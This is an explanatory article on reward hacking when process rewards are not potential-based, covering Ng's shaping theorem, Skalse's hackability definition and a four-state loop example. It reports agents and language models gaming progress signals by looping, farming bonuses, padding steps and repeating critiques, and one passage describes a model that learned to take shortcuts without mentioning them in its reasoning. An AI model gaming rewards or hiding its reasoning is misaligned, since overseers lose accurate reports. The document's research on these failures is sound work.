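# Reward hacking through process rewards that are not true potentials

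## Process rewards, potentials and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. Researchers have used the method for robots and board games, and since 2022 AI companies have used it on a large scale to train language models.

In many of these tasks, the reward that matters comes only at the end, such as when a robot reaches the door or a program passes its tests. Learning from such a rare signal is slow, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress along the way. If the agent can get more reward by collecting these than by finishing the task, it may learn to go in circles, add unnecessary work or delay finishing. Whether this can happen depends largely on the form of the added reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and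 Russell, 1999) proved that one form, the change in a *potential*, never alters which behaviour is best, but many progress signals don't have that form.

### Basic terms

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in a *state*, s, and picks an *action*, a. The environment then moves to a next state, s′, possibly at random, and gives a reward, r. A *policy*, π, gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, though some tasks have no end.

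The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³ = 0.729. Because returns may depend on chance, we measure a policy π by its average return, J(π). A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J.

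Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Appending the token gives the next state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The episode ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. Nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1.

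An *outcome reward* is given for the final result of a task, such as a correct answer. A *process reward* is given at intermediate steps for apparent progress. Outcome rewards are usually *sparse*, meaning they arrive rarely, whereas a *dense* reward arrives at most steps. A dense reward that a designer adds to the task's own reward, r, to speed up learning is called a *shaping reward*, F. The agent then trains on r′ = r + F, in the notation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

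For language models the process reward often comes from a *process reward model* (PRM), a second model that has learned to score the separate steps of a solution. In one common design, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the PRM takes the problem x and the solution up to step t, and returns the score

rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)).

Here s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, f is a neural network, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The score estimates how correct or promising the latest step is. The PRM learns from labels, which can come from people who mark each step or from a program that samples many continuations of a partial solution and counts how many reach the right answer.

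### Why designers add dense rewards

A sparse reward is easy to write down but hard to learn from. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the agent has to explore without feedback until it stumbles on a solution. The problem is much worse for longer tasks. If a solution takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it produces a fully correct solution about once in 200 attempts.

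An outcome reward also doesn't show which steps were good. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, explain how this affects group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so when only the last step of a solution is wrong, it also penalizes all the good steps before it. When every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, the rewards are all the same and the model does not change.

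Early results with PRMs were encouraging. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels for single steps of mathematical solutions and trained a PRM on them. A language model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the PRM picked the one with the highest product of estimated probabilities that each step was correct. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, clearly more than a reward model trained only on final results. But Lightman and colleagues did not use the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, and a score that works well for choosing among finished solutions may become unreliable once another model is trained to raise it. On grade-school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that feedback on outcomes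 was enough for correct final answers and needed fewer labels, though feedback on the process helped where the reasoning itself had to be right.

Dense rewards can also take a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues tested a reward that scores each part of a solution by sampling continuations from it, and those continuations made up 91% of the text the model generated in training. After the same number of updates, a small model trained with this reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with outcome rewards only, but it was 14.3 points less accurate when both had generated the same amount of text. The largest model in these experiments had four billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics problems with short solutions. The tradeoff could well be different for an agent that works for hours before it receives any outcome reward, which is also the setting where developers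 are most tempted to add process rewards.

Process rewards also carry a safety risk. Yang and colleagues observe that each added reward gives the policy something new to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to exploit.

### What makes a reward hackable

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward used in training while the intended objective falls; "gaming" has the same sense here. The formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let R₁ be the intended reward and R₂ the proxy, the reward on which the agent actually trains. Write J₁ and J₂ for the average returns under each, and let Π be the set of policies under consideration. The pair R₁, R₂ is *hackable* if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

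J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π would look like an improvement during training but would actually make the policy worse. If no such two policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable. The pair can still be unhackable if the proxy treats two policies as equal when one is better.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only attic cleaning is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2.

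*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates the same definition for a language model trained with GRPO, where J is the average reward over the training prompts and the model's responses to them.

Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that choose actions according to the current state, only two kinds of reward pair are unhackable. Either both rewards rank all policies in the same order, or one reward gives every policy the same return and so provides nothing to learn from. The same is true when the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies. Exceptions exist when the policy set Π is finite, under a small extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added to the original theorem. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary of the work, Skalse expects these exceptions to have little practical use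 because they arise from tiny adjustments to the intended reward.

Let R₁ be the outcome reward and R₂ the outcome reward plus the shaping reward F. If F changes the order of the policies at all, and neither R₁ nor R₂ gives every policy the same value, then for some pair of policies, training on R₂ pushes toward the one with the lower outcome reward.

Training will not necessarily find such a pair. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that knowing a pair of reward functions is hackable does not show whether the trained policy does good or harm. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. They count a proxy as hackable if it correlates with the true reward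 under the base policy but its optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy. Skalse's definition suits the study of shaping rewards better, because it concerns the reward itself and does not require predicting what the learning algorithm will do. Whether hacking then occurs has to be observed. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), for example, the process reward of a video-editing agent kept rising while its outcome reward fell.

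### A loop with four states

A small task with four states, A, B, C and G, shows the problem in numbers. The agent can only move from A to B. At B it can move to C or to the goal, G. It can only move from C back to A, so A→B→C→A is a loop. Entering G gives a reward of 2. G is an absorbing state, so the agent then stays there and receives no further reward. γ is 0.9.

The agent starts at A and makes its only decision at B. Its return is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it goes to the goal and 0 if it loops forever.

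Now a designer notices that B lies on the way to the goal, and adds a progress bonus of 1 for every move from A to B. Going to the goal then returns

1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

An agent that loops collects the bonus again every three steps, each time at 0.729 of its previous worth. Its return is

1 + 0.729 + 0.729² + … = 1/(1 − 0.729) = 3.69.

So the agent loops forever and never reaches the goal. In the definition, π is looping, with J₁ = 0 and J₂ = 3.69, and π′ is going to the goal, with J₁ = 1.8 and J₂ = 2.8. An agent that leaves the loop for G half the time earns 1.42 on the task itself and 2.99 with the bonus. The more often the agent leaves, the higher its task return and the lower its training return, so training drives it away from the goal at every stage.

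In this case, a bonus below about 0.67 would make going to the goal the better choice again. But that threshold depends on the length of the loop, the discount factor and the reward at the goal, and in a large task a designer seldom knows every loop that the agent might find.

### Paying for changes in a potential

A potential, Φ, assigns one number to each state, however the agent got there. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares it to a topographic map, with the potential as the height of the ground. A *potential-based reward* pays for the change in height, with the discount factor applied to the new state:

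F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent earns something for climbing and, roughly speaking, gives it back on the way down.

Let the four states have potentials Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1, Φ(C) = 0.5 and Φ(G) = 0, and suppose the resulting reward replaces the bonus.

| Move | Task reward | Progress bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B→C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55 |
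| C→A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| B→G | 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

The move from A to B still earns an immediate reward, almost as large as before. But one lap of the loop now returns

0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.55) + 0.81 × (−0.5) = 0.9 − 0.495 − 0.405 = 0,

and any number of laps returns 0 as well. Going to the goal returns

0.9 + 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 1.8.

These are exactly the returns of the task without any shaping reward, and the agent goes to the goal.

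The potential in this example is inaccurate, since C has a higher potential than A even though C is three moves from the goal and A is two. This error does not change which policies are optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that, in tasks that end, the set of optimal policies stays the same whether or not the potential is accurate, provided that every terminal state has potential zero. G meets that condition here.

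The form of the reward also matters for PRMs. A designer can reward the agent at each step with a PRM's score or with the discounted change in that score from one step to the next. These are different rewards, even though both are computed from the same model's scores.

In the four-state task, the bonus keeps the agent in the loop while the potential-based reward lets it reach the goal, even though both would have looked to the designer like sensible rewards for getting to B. What property separates the two signals? How can a designer tell before training which kind a given signal is, and what should the designer do if it is like the bonus?

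## How agents exploit progress signals

Loops like the one in the four-state task appeared in experiments as early as the 1990s. Language models have since produced exploits that a robot could not, because they also control how many steps their text has and what each step contains. In all of these cases, the designers rewarded something that normally accompanies progress, and the agent learned to produce it without making progress.

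### Going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to keep its balance and find its way at the same time, so at first it hardly ever arrived. To speed up learning, they rewarded the agent whenever it made progress toward the goal, but they did not penalize it for riding away. So the agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting reward on the part that led toward the goal.

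A made-up example shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent earns 1 for every metre the bicycle gets closer to a goal 100 metres away. Riding directly to the goal earns 100 in progress rewards. If the agent instead rides in a circle 10 metres across, each lap earns 10, because it gets 10 metres closer on one half and receives no penalty for moving 10 metres away on the other. After eleven laps it has earned more than it would from the direct ride, and it can keep going. If the designers also subtracted 1 for every metre the bicycle moved away from the goal, each lap would earn exactly 0.

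A soccer robot from the same period learned a much shorter loop. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), the robot was supposed to score goals, and its designers added a reward for getting the ball. It learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score. The slides describe such rewards as hard to balance. A robot can touch the ball hundreds of times in the time it takes to score once, so even a small reward per touch can outweigh the reward for a goal.

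By 1999, cases like these were well known as "bugs" in reward shaping, and Ng and colleagues traced some of them to rewards that are not potential-based. Such cases have continued to occur. For example, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that went around in circles instead of finishing the race.

Language models make the same mistake when they write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write shaping rewards for MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world puzzles. For a puzzle where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, one generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle in only about 5% of episodes.

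A reward of 0.02 looks harmless, but the agent could collect it on almost every move. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, stepping forward on every move of a very long episode returns up to

0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2,

whereas MiniGrid pays at most 1 for reaching the goal. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*.

The designers had good reason to want a shaping reward, because without one the agent solved the puzzle in only 2.3% of episodes. With rewards that the language model wrote in a single attempt, the average success rate rose to 58.3%, though some of these rewards worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. In an easier puzzle, where the agent must find its way past lava, rewards written by the same procedure lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%. A poorly formed shaping reward can therefore be worse than none, even in a task the agent could have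 learned without one.

One fix is to give each bonus only once per episode. Wang and colleagues note that this stops the agent from accumulating the bonus but can still change which behaviour it prefers. They consider repeated bonuses the bigger problem in tasks that end, because they favour long episodes.

### Collecting bonuses without finishing

An agent can exploit progress rewards without returning to the same state. If it can keep earning them for as long as the episode lasts, finishing the task means giving up further reward.

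Students recorded this in program repair in a small project for a 2026 Stanford course. They trained a very small neural network, with about 7,000 parameters, to direct a language model that did the programming. At each of up to 20 steps, this controller picked one of eight actions, such as editing the program, generating a new test, running the tests or terminating. It earned +1 if it terminated while the program passed the visible tests, and 0 otherwise.

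The students then added four bonuses and four penalties to encourage careful checking. The last column of the table is calculated from the size of each bonus and the step budget.

| Term | Amount | Most it could add in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 | 0.20 |
| Each failing test repaired | +0.05 | depends on the number of tests |
| New valid test | +0.05 | 1.00 |
| New test that catches the existing bug | +0.10 | 2.00 |
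| Repeating an action | −0.02 | – |
| Generating redundant tests | −0.02 | – |
| Syntax error | −0.05 | – |
| Terminating without testing | −0.05 | – |

All five training runs with these eight terms produced a controller that solved none of the 29 held-out problems. The students also trained a controller without the terms, which received only a small penalty at the end for the text and tests it had used, and it solved about 78%. The controller trained with the terms spent 31% of its actions running tests and 4% ending the episode, compared with 8% and 19% for the other controller. Its episodes averaged 14.5 steps, compared with 5.2. It also called the language model about nine times per problem, although the language model alone solved 79% of the problems with one call each.

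Four of the five runs learned the task before failing at it. Around the ninth of 62 training updates, their controllers solved 80% to 90% of a smaller set of test problems. From the 29th update on, none of them solved any.

The bonuses could outweigh the +1 for finishing. A controller that spent all 20 steps generating tests that caught the bug would collect 20 × 0.15 = 3. Even if the penalties for repetition and redundancy applied at every step, it would still collect 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. The largest bonus was available only while the program still had a bug, so repairing the program made that bonus unavailable. The bonus for repaired tests also had the same flaw as the bicycle's reward, since no term penalized an edit that made working tests fail.

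The extra test runs earned very little. The controller ran the tests in 31% of its 14.5 steps per episode, or four or five times, and only the first run after each edit earned a bonus. These bonuses total at most 0.09 per episode, less than a tenth of the reward for finishing. The students describe the controller as farming the bonuses for running and generating tests. If so, most of the bonus reward must have come from generating tests.

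The +1 did not expire, so a controller could collect bonuses for most of the budget, repair the program, terminate on the last step and earn both. The bonuses therefore did not need to add up to more than 1 to cause trouble, because any small expected gain from one more step was a reason to delay terminating. A perfect learner would still have terminated on the last step. This controller probably stopped terminating altogether, because as it terminated less often, it received the +1 less often and had less and less evidence that terminating was worth anything.

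The evaluation method may also partly explain the exact zeros. In training, the controller sampled its actions according to their probabilities, but the evaluation was deterministic. If the controller always took its most probable action during evaluation, it would almost never take an action with a probability of about 4%.

This experiment was small, with one set of eight terms and about 4,000 training steps per run, and the students did not remove the terms one by one to find which one caused the collapse. They did fix the bonus for testing after an edit, which had originally rewarded every test run, so that it rewarded only the first, but the controller still collapsed. Fixing a loophole in one term does not ensure that the other seven have none.

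### Splitting and merging steps

A language model chooses where each step of its written solution begins and ends. If the reward depends on the number of steps, the model can raise its reward without changing the mathematics. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening with the same PRM both through more steps and through fewer.

Their PRM was a language model with 14 billion parameters. It wrote a short justification for each step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and ended with a verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train a smaller model on mathematics problems with GRPO, with 16 solutions per problem. One of the rewards they tried was

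reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y.

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number the PRM marked correct, and y is 1 if the final verdict was favourable and 0 if not. A solution in the wrong format received no reward.

The first part of this reward is an average, so extra steps can dilute a mistake. A solution with one wrong step out of five gets 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 for its steps. If the model breaks the other four into 38 trivial ones, that rises to 0.4 × 38/39 = 0.39, even though the wrong step is still there and the verdict is unchanged. Padding doesn't help a solution whose steps are all marked correct, since k/n is already 1, but during training the model can't predict with certainty which of its steps the PRM will reject.

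The number of steps in the model's solutions rose steadily during training. In one example from Rahman and colleagues, the model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps after 80 training steps, and in 39 after 270. Several of the added steps only restated the notation or announced what came next. Both solutions reached the correct answer, so the only harm in this example was extra length. Overall, though, this reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

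Another reward gave each correct step 1/K and each incorrect step −1/K, where K is the number of steps. A flawless solution then earns 1 in total whether it has two steps or forty, which seemed to rule out padding. But with this reward, the model began to put its entire solution into a single step.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division by K, because a single correct step gets the full 1 while each of ten correct steps gets only 0.1. The total is the same in both cases, so the division cannot be the whole explanation. The rest comes from the way the method normalized the rewards. It subtracted the average reward per step, μ, taken over all steps of all 16 solutions, and divided by the standard deviation, σ. Each step was then credited with the sum of these normalized rewards from that step to the end. In a flawless solution with K steps, the first step therefore receives

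K × (1/K − μ)/σ = (1 − Kμ)/σ.

If μ is positive, each additional step lowers the total reward by μ/σ. With μ = 0.05, the first step of a ten-step solution receives 0.5/σ, while a one-step solution receives 0.95/σ. Later steps receive even less, because fewer rewards remain to be summed. If most steps in the group are wrong, μ is negative, and extra steps raise the total instead.

Merging the steps also made a low score less likely. The PRM still tried to divide the single step into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, so the whole solution got a favourable step score.

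A third method used the marks to decide which steps to learn from. If the PRM rated a solution above the group's average, the method reinforced only the steps marked correct. If the PRM rated it below the average, the method penalized only the steps marked incorrect. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew longer throughout training. The PRM had trouble evaluating such long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect. As a result, the method reinforced nearly every step of above-average solutions and penalized almost no steps of below-average ones.

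The PRM itself was reasonably good. When Rahman and colleagues used only its final verdict as the reward and enforced the format, the trained model averaged 47.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for a model trained with the known correct answers. The problems with the step scores came largely from the formulas that combined them.

### Repeating a point that scores

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to critique two answers to the same question and then choose the better one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model in 2025, gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct choices. Wang and colleagues therefore added a process reward for critiques that resembled human reviewers' critiques.

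The training reward at first measured how closely the model's critiques resembled a human reviewer's by *recall*, the share of the reviewer's points that also appear in the model's critiques. Adding another critique can never lower recall, so the model learned to write far too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

They then switched to the *F1 score*, which combines recall, R, with *precision*, P, the share of the model's critiques that match a human one:

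F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Irrelevant critiques now lower the score by reducing P, but repeating a matching critique can raise it. Suppose the human reviewer made two points, and the model writes four critiques, of which one matches. Then P = 1/4, R = 1/2 and F1 = 0.33. If the model writes the matching critique four times, and each copy counts as a match, four of its seven critiques match. P rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53. In the main design, the model earned the process reward only if F1 was above 0.5, so in this example three extra copies of the matching critique are enough to earn it.

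In long training runs, the model learned to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, and the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward for choosing the better answer declined. Wang and colleagues then instructed the language model that computed the similarity to check for repeated arguments before computing it. They report this as a practical observation and give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

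The decline in the outcome reward is somewhat surprising. In the main design, the model could earn the process reward only when it chose the right answer, so repetition could not make up for a wrong choice. Under such a rule, however, the model still gains by repeating itself when its answer is right.

### Changing what is written and not what is done

A process signal can also penalize an undesirable step. If the penalty is based on what the agent writes, the agent can avoid it by writing something else.

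*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning, where it works through a task before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. To anyone reading the reasoning, the drop in discussed shortcuts would have looked like a large improvement.

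The incentives are easy to write down. Let a shortcut gain the model an amount g, and let the penalty for a shortcut that shows up in the reasoning be p. The model then has three options:

| What the model does | Gain |
|---|---|
| Takes no shortcut | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut and writes about it | g − p |
| Takes a shortcut and doesn't write about it | g |

As long as g is positive, the model does best by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, whatever the size of the penalty p. A larger p only makes shortcuts that the model mentions less attractive. In practice, a model may find it hard to take a complicated shortcut without reasoning about it in writing, which would make staying silent less rewarding. But the rise in unmentioned shortcuts suggests that this difficulty did not stop the model here.

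Developers read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached its result, and the penalty taught the model to leave out the part they most wanted to see. This harm differs from that of a loop or a padded solution. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### Paying for the route and misjudging the state

These exploits come from two different faults, though some signals have both.

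In the first case, the total reward depends on the route the agent takes. The bicycle agent received a reward only when it had moved closer to the goal, but it could still end up where it started with a net gain. The bonuses for program repair, the reward for forward steps in MiniGrid, and the rewards that depended on the number of steps in a solution had the same fault. Even if a PRM had marked every step correctly, a model could still have diluted one mistake with 38 trivial steps.

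In the second, the signal scores the state incorrectly. The clearest example is an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who rewarded only their PRM's final verdict and did not check the format. The model learned to attempt the problem and then append a different one that it could solve. When asked how many minutes a walk took, including a stop at a coffee shop, it answered 2.5 instead of 204. It then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, which was unrelated to the question, and the PRM gave the response the full reward of 1. Training rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems dropped to almost zero.

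This model received a single reward at the end, and that reward was wrong. It was not going in circles or collecting a bonus at every step. Rahman and colleagues saw something similar when they used no PRM and treated the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 150 training steps, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

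The repeated critiques are mainly an example of this second fault, because the similarity score was higher for a text with four copies of a point than for a text with one. In Google's training run, the penalty was the same whether the model took no shortcut or took one without mentioning it.

The potential form excludes only the first fault. With a potential-based reward, the bicycle would gain nothing by circling, just as the agent in the four-state task gained nothing from its loop. If a model is rewarded for the change in a potential at each step, and γ is 1, splitting a solution into more steps doesn't change the total reward, as long as the starting and ending potentials stay the same.

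Using a potential does not correct a wrong judgment about the state. If Rahman and colleagues had rewarded their model for changes in the PRM's estimate that the answer is correct, appending the matrix problem would still have raised that estimate from near 0 to 1, and the model would have been rewarded for the increase. They could have prevented this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every solution, which would subtract the increase from the total reward. But training would still need an outcome reward to tell right answers from wrong ones, and in this experiment that reward came from the same PRM.

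## Why a potential difference cannot change the best policy

In the four-state task, the potential-based rewards cancelled around the loop. They cancel in much the same way in any environment, so they give the agent no reason to prefer one route over another. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other form of shaping reward can change the best policy in some environment.

### How the payments cancel

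Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. After discounting, its first three shaping rewards are

| Step | Discounted shaping reward |
|---|---|
| s₀→s₁ | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| s₁→s₂ | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| s₂→s₃ | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

The first row adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After t steps only the two ends are left:

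total shaping reward = γᵗΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀).

This is a telescoping sum. Suppose γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, meaning that it stays between −B and B for some number B. The size of γᵗΦ(sₜ) is then at most γᵗB, which shrinks to zero as the run goes on. With γ = 0.9 and B = 1, it is at most about 0.005 after 50 steps. The total shaping reward over an infinite run is therefore −Φ(s₀). If the run stops after finitely many steps, γᵗΦ(sₜ) remains, and it has to be the same however the run ends to guarantee that the best policy doesn't change.

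The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. In an environment with chance events the cancellation happens in each separate run, and so it also holds on average:

J′(π) = J(π) − average of Φ(s₀).

Here J′ is the average return with the shaping reward and J is the average return without it. Shaping changes every policy's average return by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best and the gaps between policies stay the same. The outcome reward and the shaped reward therefore rank all policies in the same order, which makes the pair unhackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues.

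In the four-state task, the agent started at A, where the potential is 0, so the shaped returns equaled the original ones. If it starts at B, where the potential is 1, every return falls by 1. Going to the goal then returns 1 instead of 2, and looping forever returns −1 instead of 0.

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single moves around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but cancellation stops the agent from raising its total by looping. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent can stand still in a state with potential −1. Each step of standing still earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1. Over an infinite run, these rewards add up to a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The agent would earn the same total at once by moving straight to a goal with potential 0, since 0 − (−1) = 1.

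The proof needs the bound on Φ. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows this with an endless line of numbered states. In a simple version, the agent starts at 0, picks a direction and can only keep moving outward. It gets a bonus of 1 for every step to the right and nothing for steps to the left. This bonus has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The potential is 0 at the start and everywhere to the left. To the right, it is 1.11, 2.35 and 3.72 at the first three states and about 1,930 at the fiftieth. It grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the leftover term approaches 10 instead of 0, and going right adds 10 more to the return than going left. This can't happen in a task with finitely many states, or with a potential taken from a PRM whose scores lie between 0 and 1.

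### The same result for single actions

Let Q(s, a) be the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. The shaping rewards from s onward total −Φ(s), whatever the agent does, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the ranking of actions in each state stays the same. The table shows this for the choice at B and includes the progress bonus for comparison.

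| Choice at B | Task reward only | With potential-based reward | With progress bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to G | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Go around the loop once, then to G | 1.46 | 0.46 | 2.27 |

The potential-based reward lowers both entries by 1, so the gap between them stays at 0.54. The bonus raises only the second entry, and one lap is enough to make the detour the better choice.

Ng and colleagues reached the identity by another route, which works directly with the best policy. The highest achievable values, Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation

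Q*(s, a) = average of [r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, r + F. So this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. For γ below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so Q* − Φ must give the highest achievable values in the shaped task.

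### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each move it shifts one entry a fraction of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The distance still to go is the error:

error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that each keep a table of Q-values. One receives the potential-based shaping reward. The other does not, but its Q-values for each state s start out higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two tables always change by the same amounts.

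In the four-state task, suppose the first learner's entries start at 0, so the second's start at the potentials, which are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. On the move from A to B, the first learner receives a shaping reward of 0.9, so its error is 0.9. The second receives no reward, but its entry for B is already 1, so its error is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. On the move from B to C, the first learner's error is −0.55, and the second's is 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55. Wiewiora's proof extends this pattern by induction, showing that if the two tables have changed equally so far, their next errors are also equal.

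The Q-tables still differ by Φ(s), but that difference is the same for every action in a state. The two learners therefore act alike if they choose actions only by comparing Q-values. This covers the usual methods, such as usually taking the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. For tasks with a small table of states, Wiewiora recommends initializing the Q-table with the potentials and leaving the rewards unchanged.

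A potential works like a set of first guesses about how good each state is. Experience corrects bad guesses, but the agent still receives a progress bonus however much it learns. Bahrpeyma cautions that the exact equivalence covers tables of values and a few related algorithms, and does not automatically extend to neural networks or other learning rules. The cancellation proof has no such restriction because it concerns the task, not how the agent learns.

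### Why every other form fails somewhere

The second half of the theorem is the converse. If F is not potential-based, there is an environment and a task reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021) reproduces the formal statement. The proof constructs that environment. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) uses a three-state construction modelled on the original proof.

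First, F must not depend on the action. Suppose F gives a higher reward for action a than for action a′ when both lead from s to s′. If both actions always lead to s′ and the task reward is slightly higher for a′, the agent should choose a′, but F makes it choose a.

Next, we choose a state E that the agent can never leave, and assume for now that F gives no reward for staying there. If F had the potential form, Φ(E) would have to be 0, and the reward for moving from any state s to E would be F(s, E) = −Φ(s). The only candidate for the potential is therefore Φ(s) = −F(s, E).

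Because F is not potential-based, the candidate must give the wrong payment for some move, say from X to Y. Call the error Δ:

Δ = F(X, Y) − [γΦ(Y) − Φ(X)] = F(X, Y) + γF(Y, E) − F(X, E).

This is the amount by which F favours the detour X→Y→E over the direct move X→E.

Finally, suppose the agent can choose between these two routes, and the task reward is Δ/2 for the direct move and zero for the detour. If Δ is positive, the direct move is better by Δ/2 on the task reward alone, but the detour is better by Δ/2 once F is added. If Δ is negative, the detour is better without F and the direct move is better with it.

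The proof can assume without loss of generality that F gives zero reward for staying at E. If F instead gives some amount c, the proof subtracts c from F at every transition. A constant reward of c at every step of an endless run is itself potential-based, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in all states, so subtracting it changes neither the ranking of policies nor whether F has the potential form.

For the progress bonus, take X = A, Y = B and E = G. The bonus gives 1 for A→B and nothing for any other transition, so Δ = 1. If the agent can also go directly from A to G for a task reward of 0.5, and the route through B gives no task reward, the bonus makes the agent go through B. The agent reaches G either way and no loop is involved, so ruling out loops does not show that a bonus is safe. The potential-based reward from the earlier table gives 0.9 for A→B and, after discounting, −0.9 for B→G, so the detour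 gains nothing.

Lu and colleagues proved both halves of the theorem for games with several players, each of whom may have a separate potential. In these games, the shaping rewards preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

### When only some moves are possible

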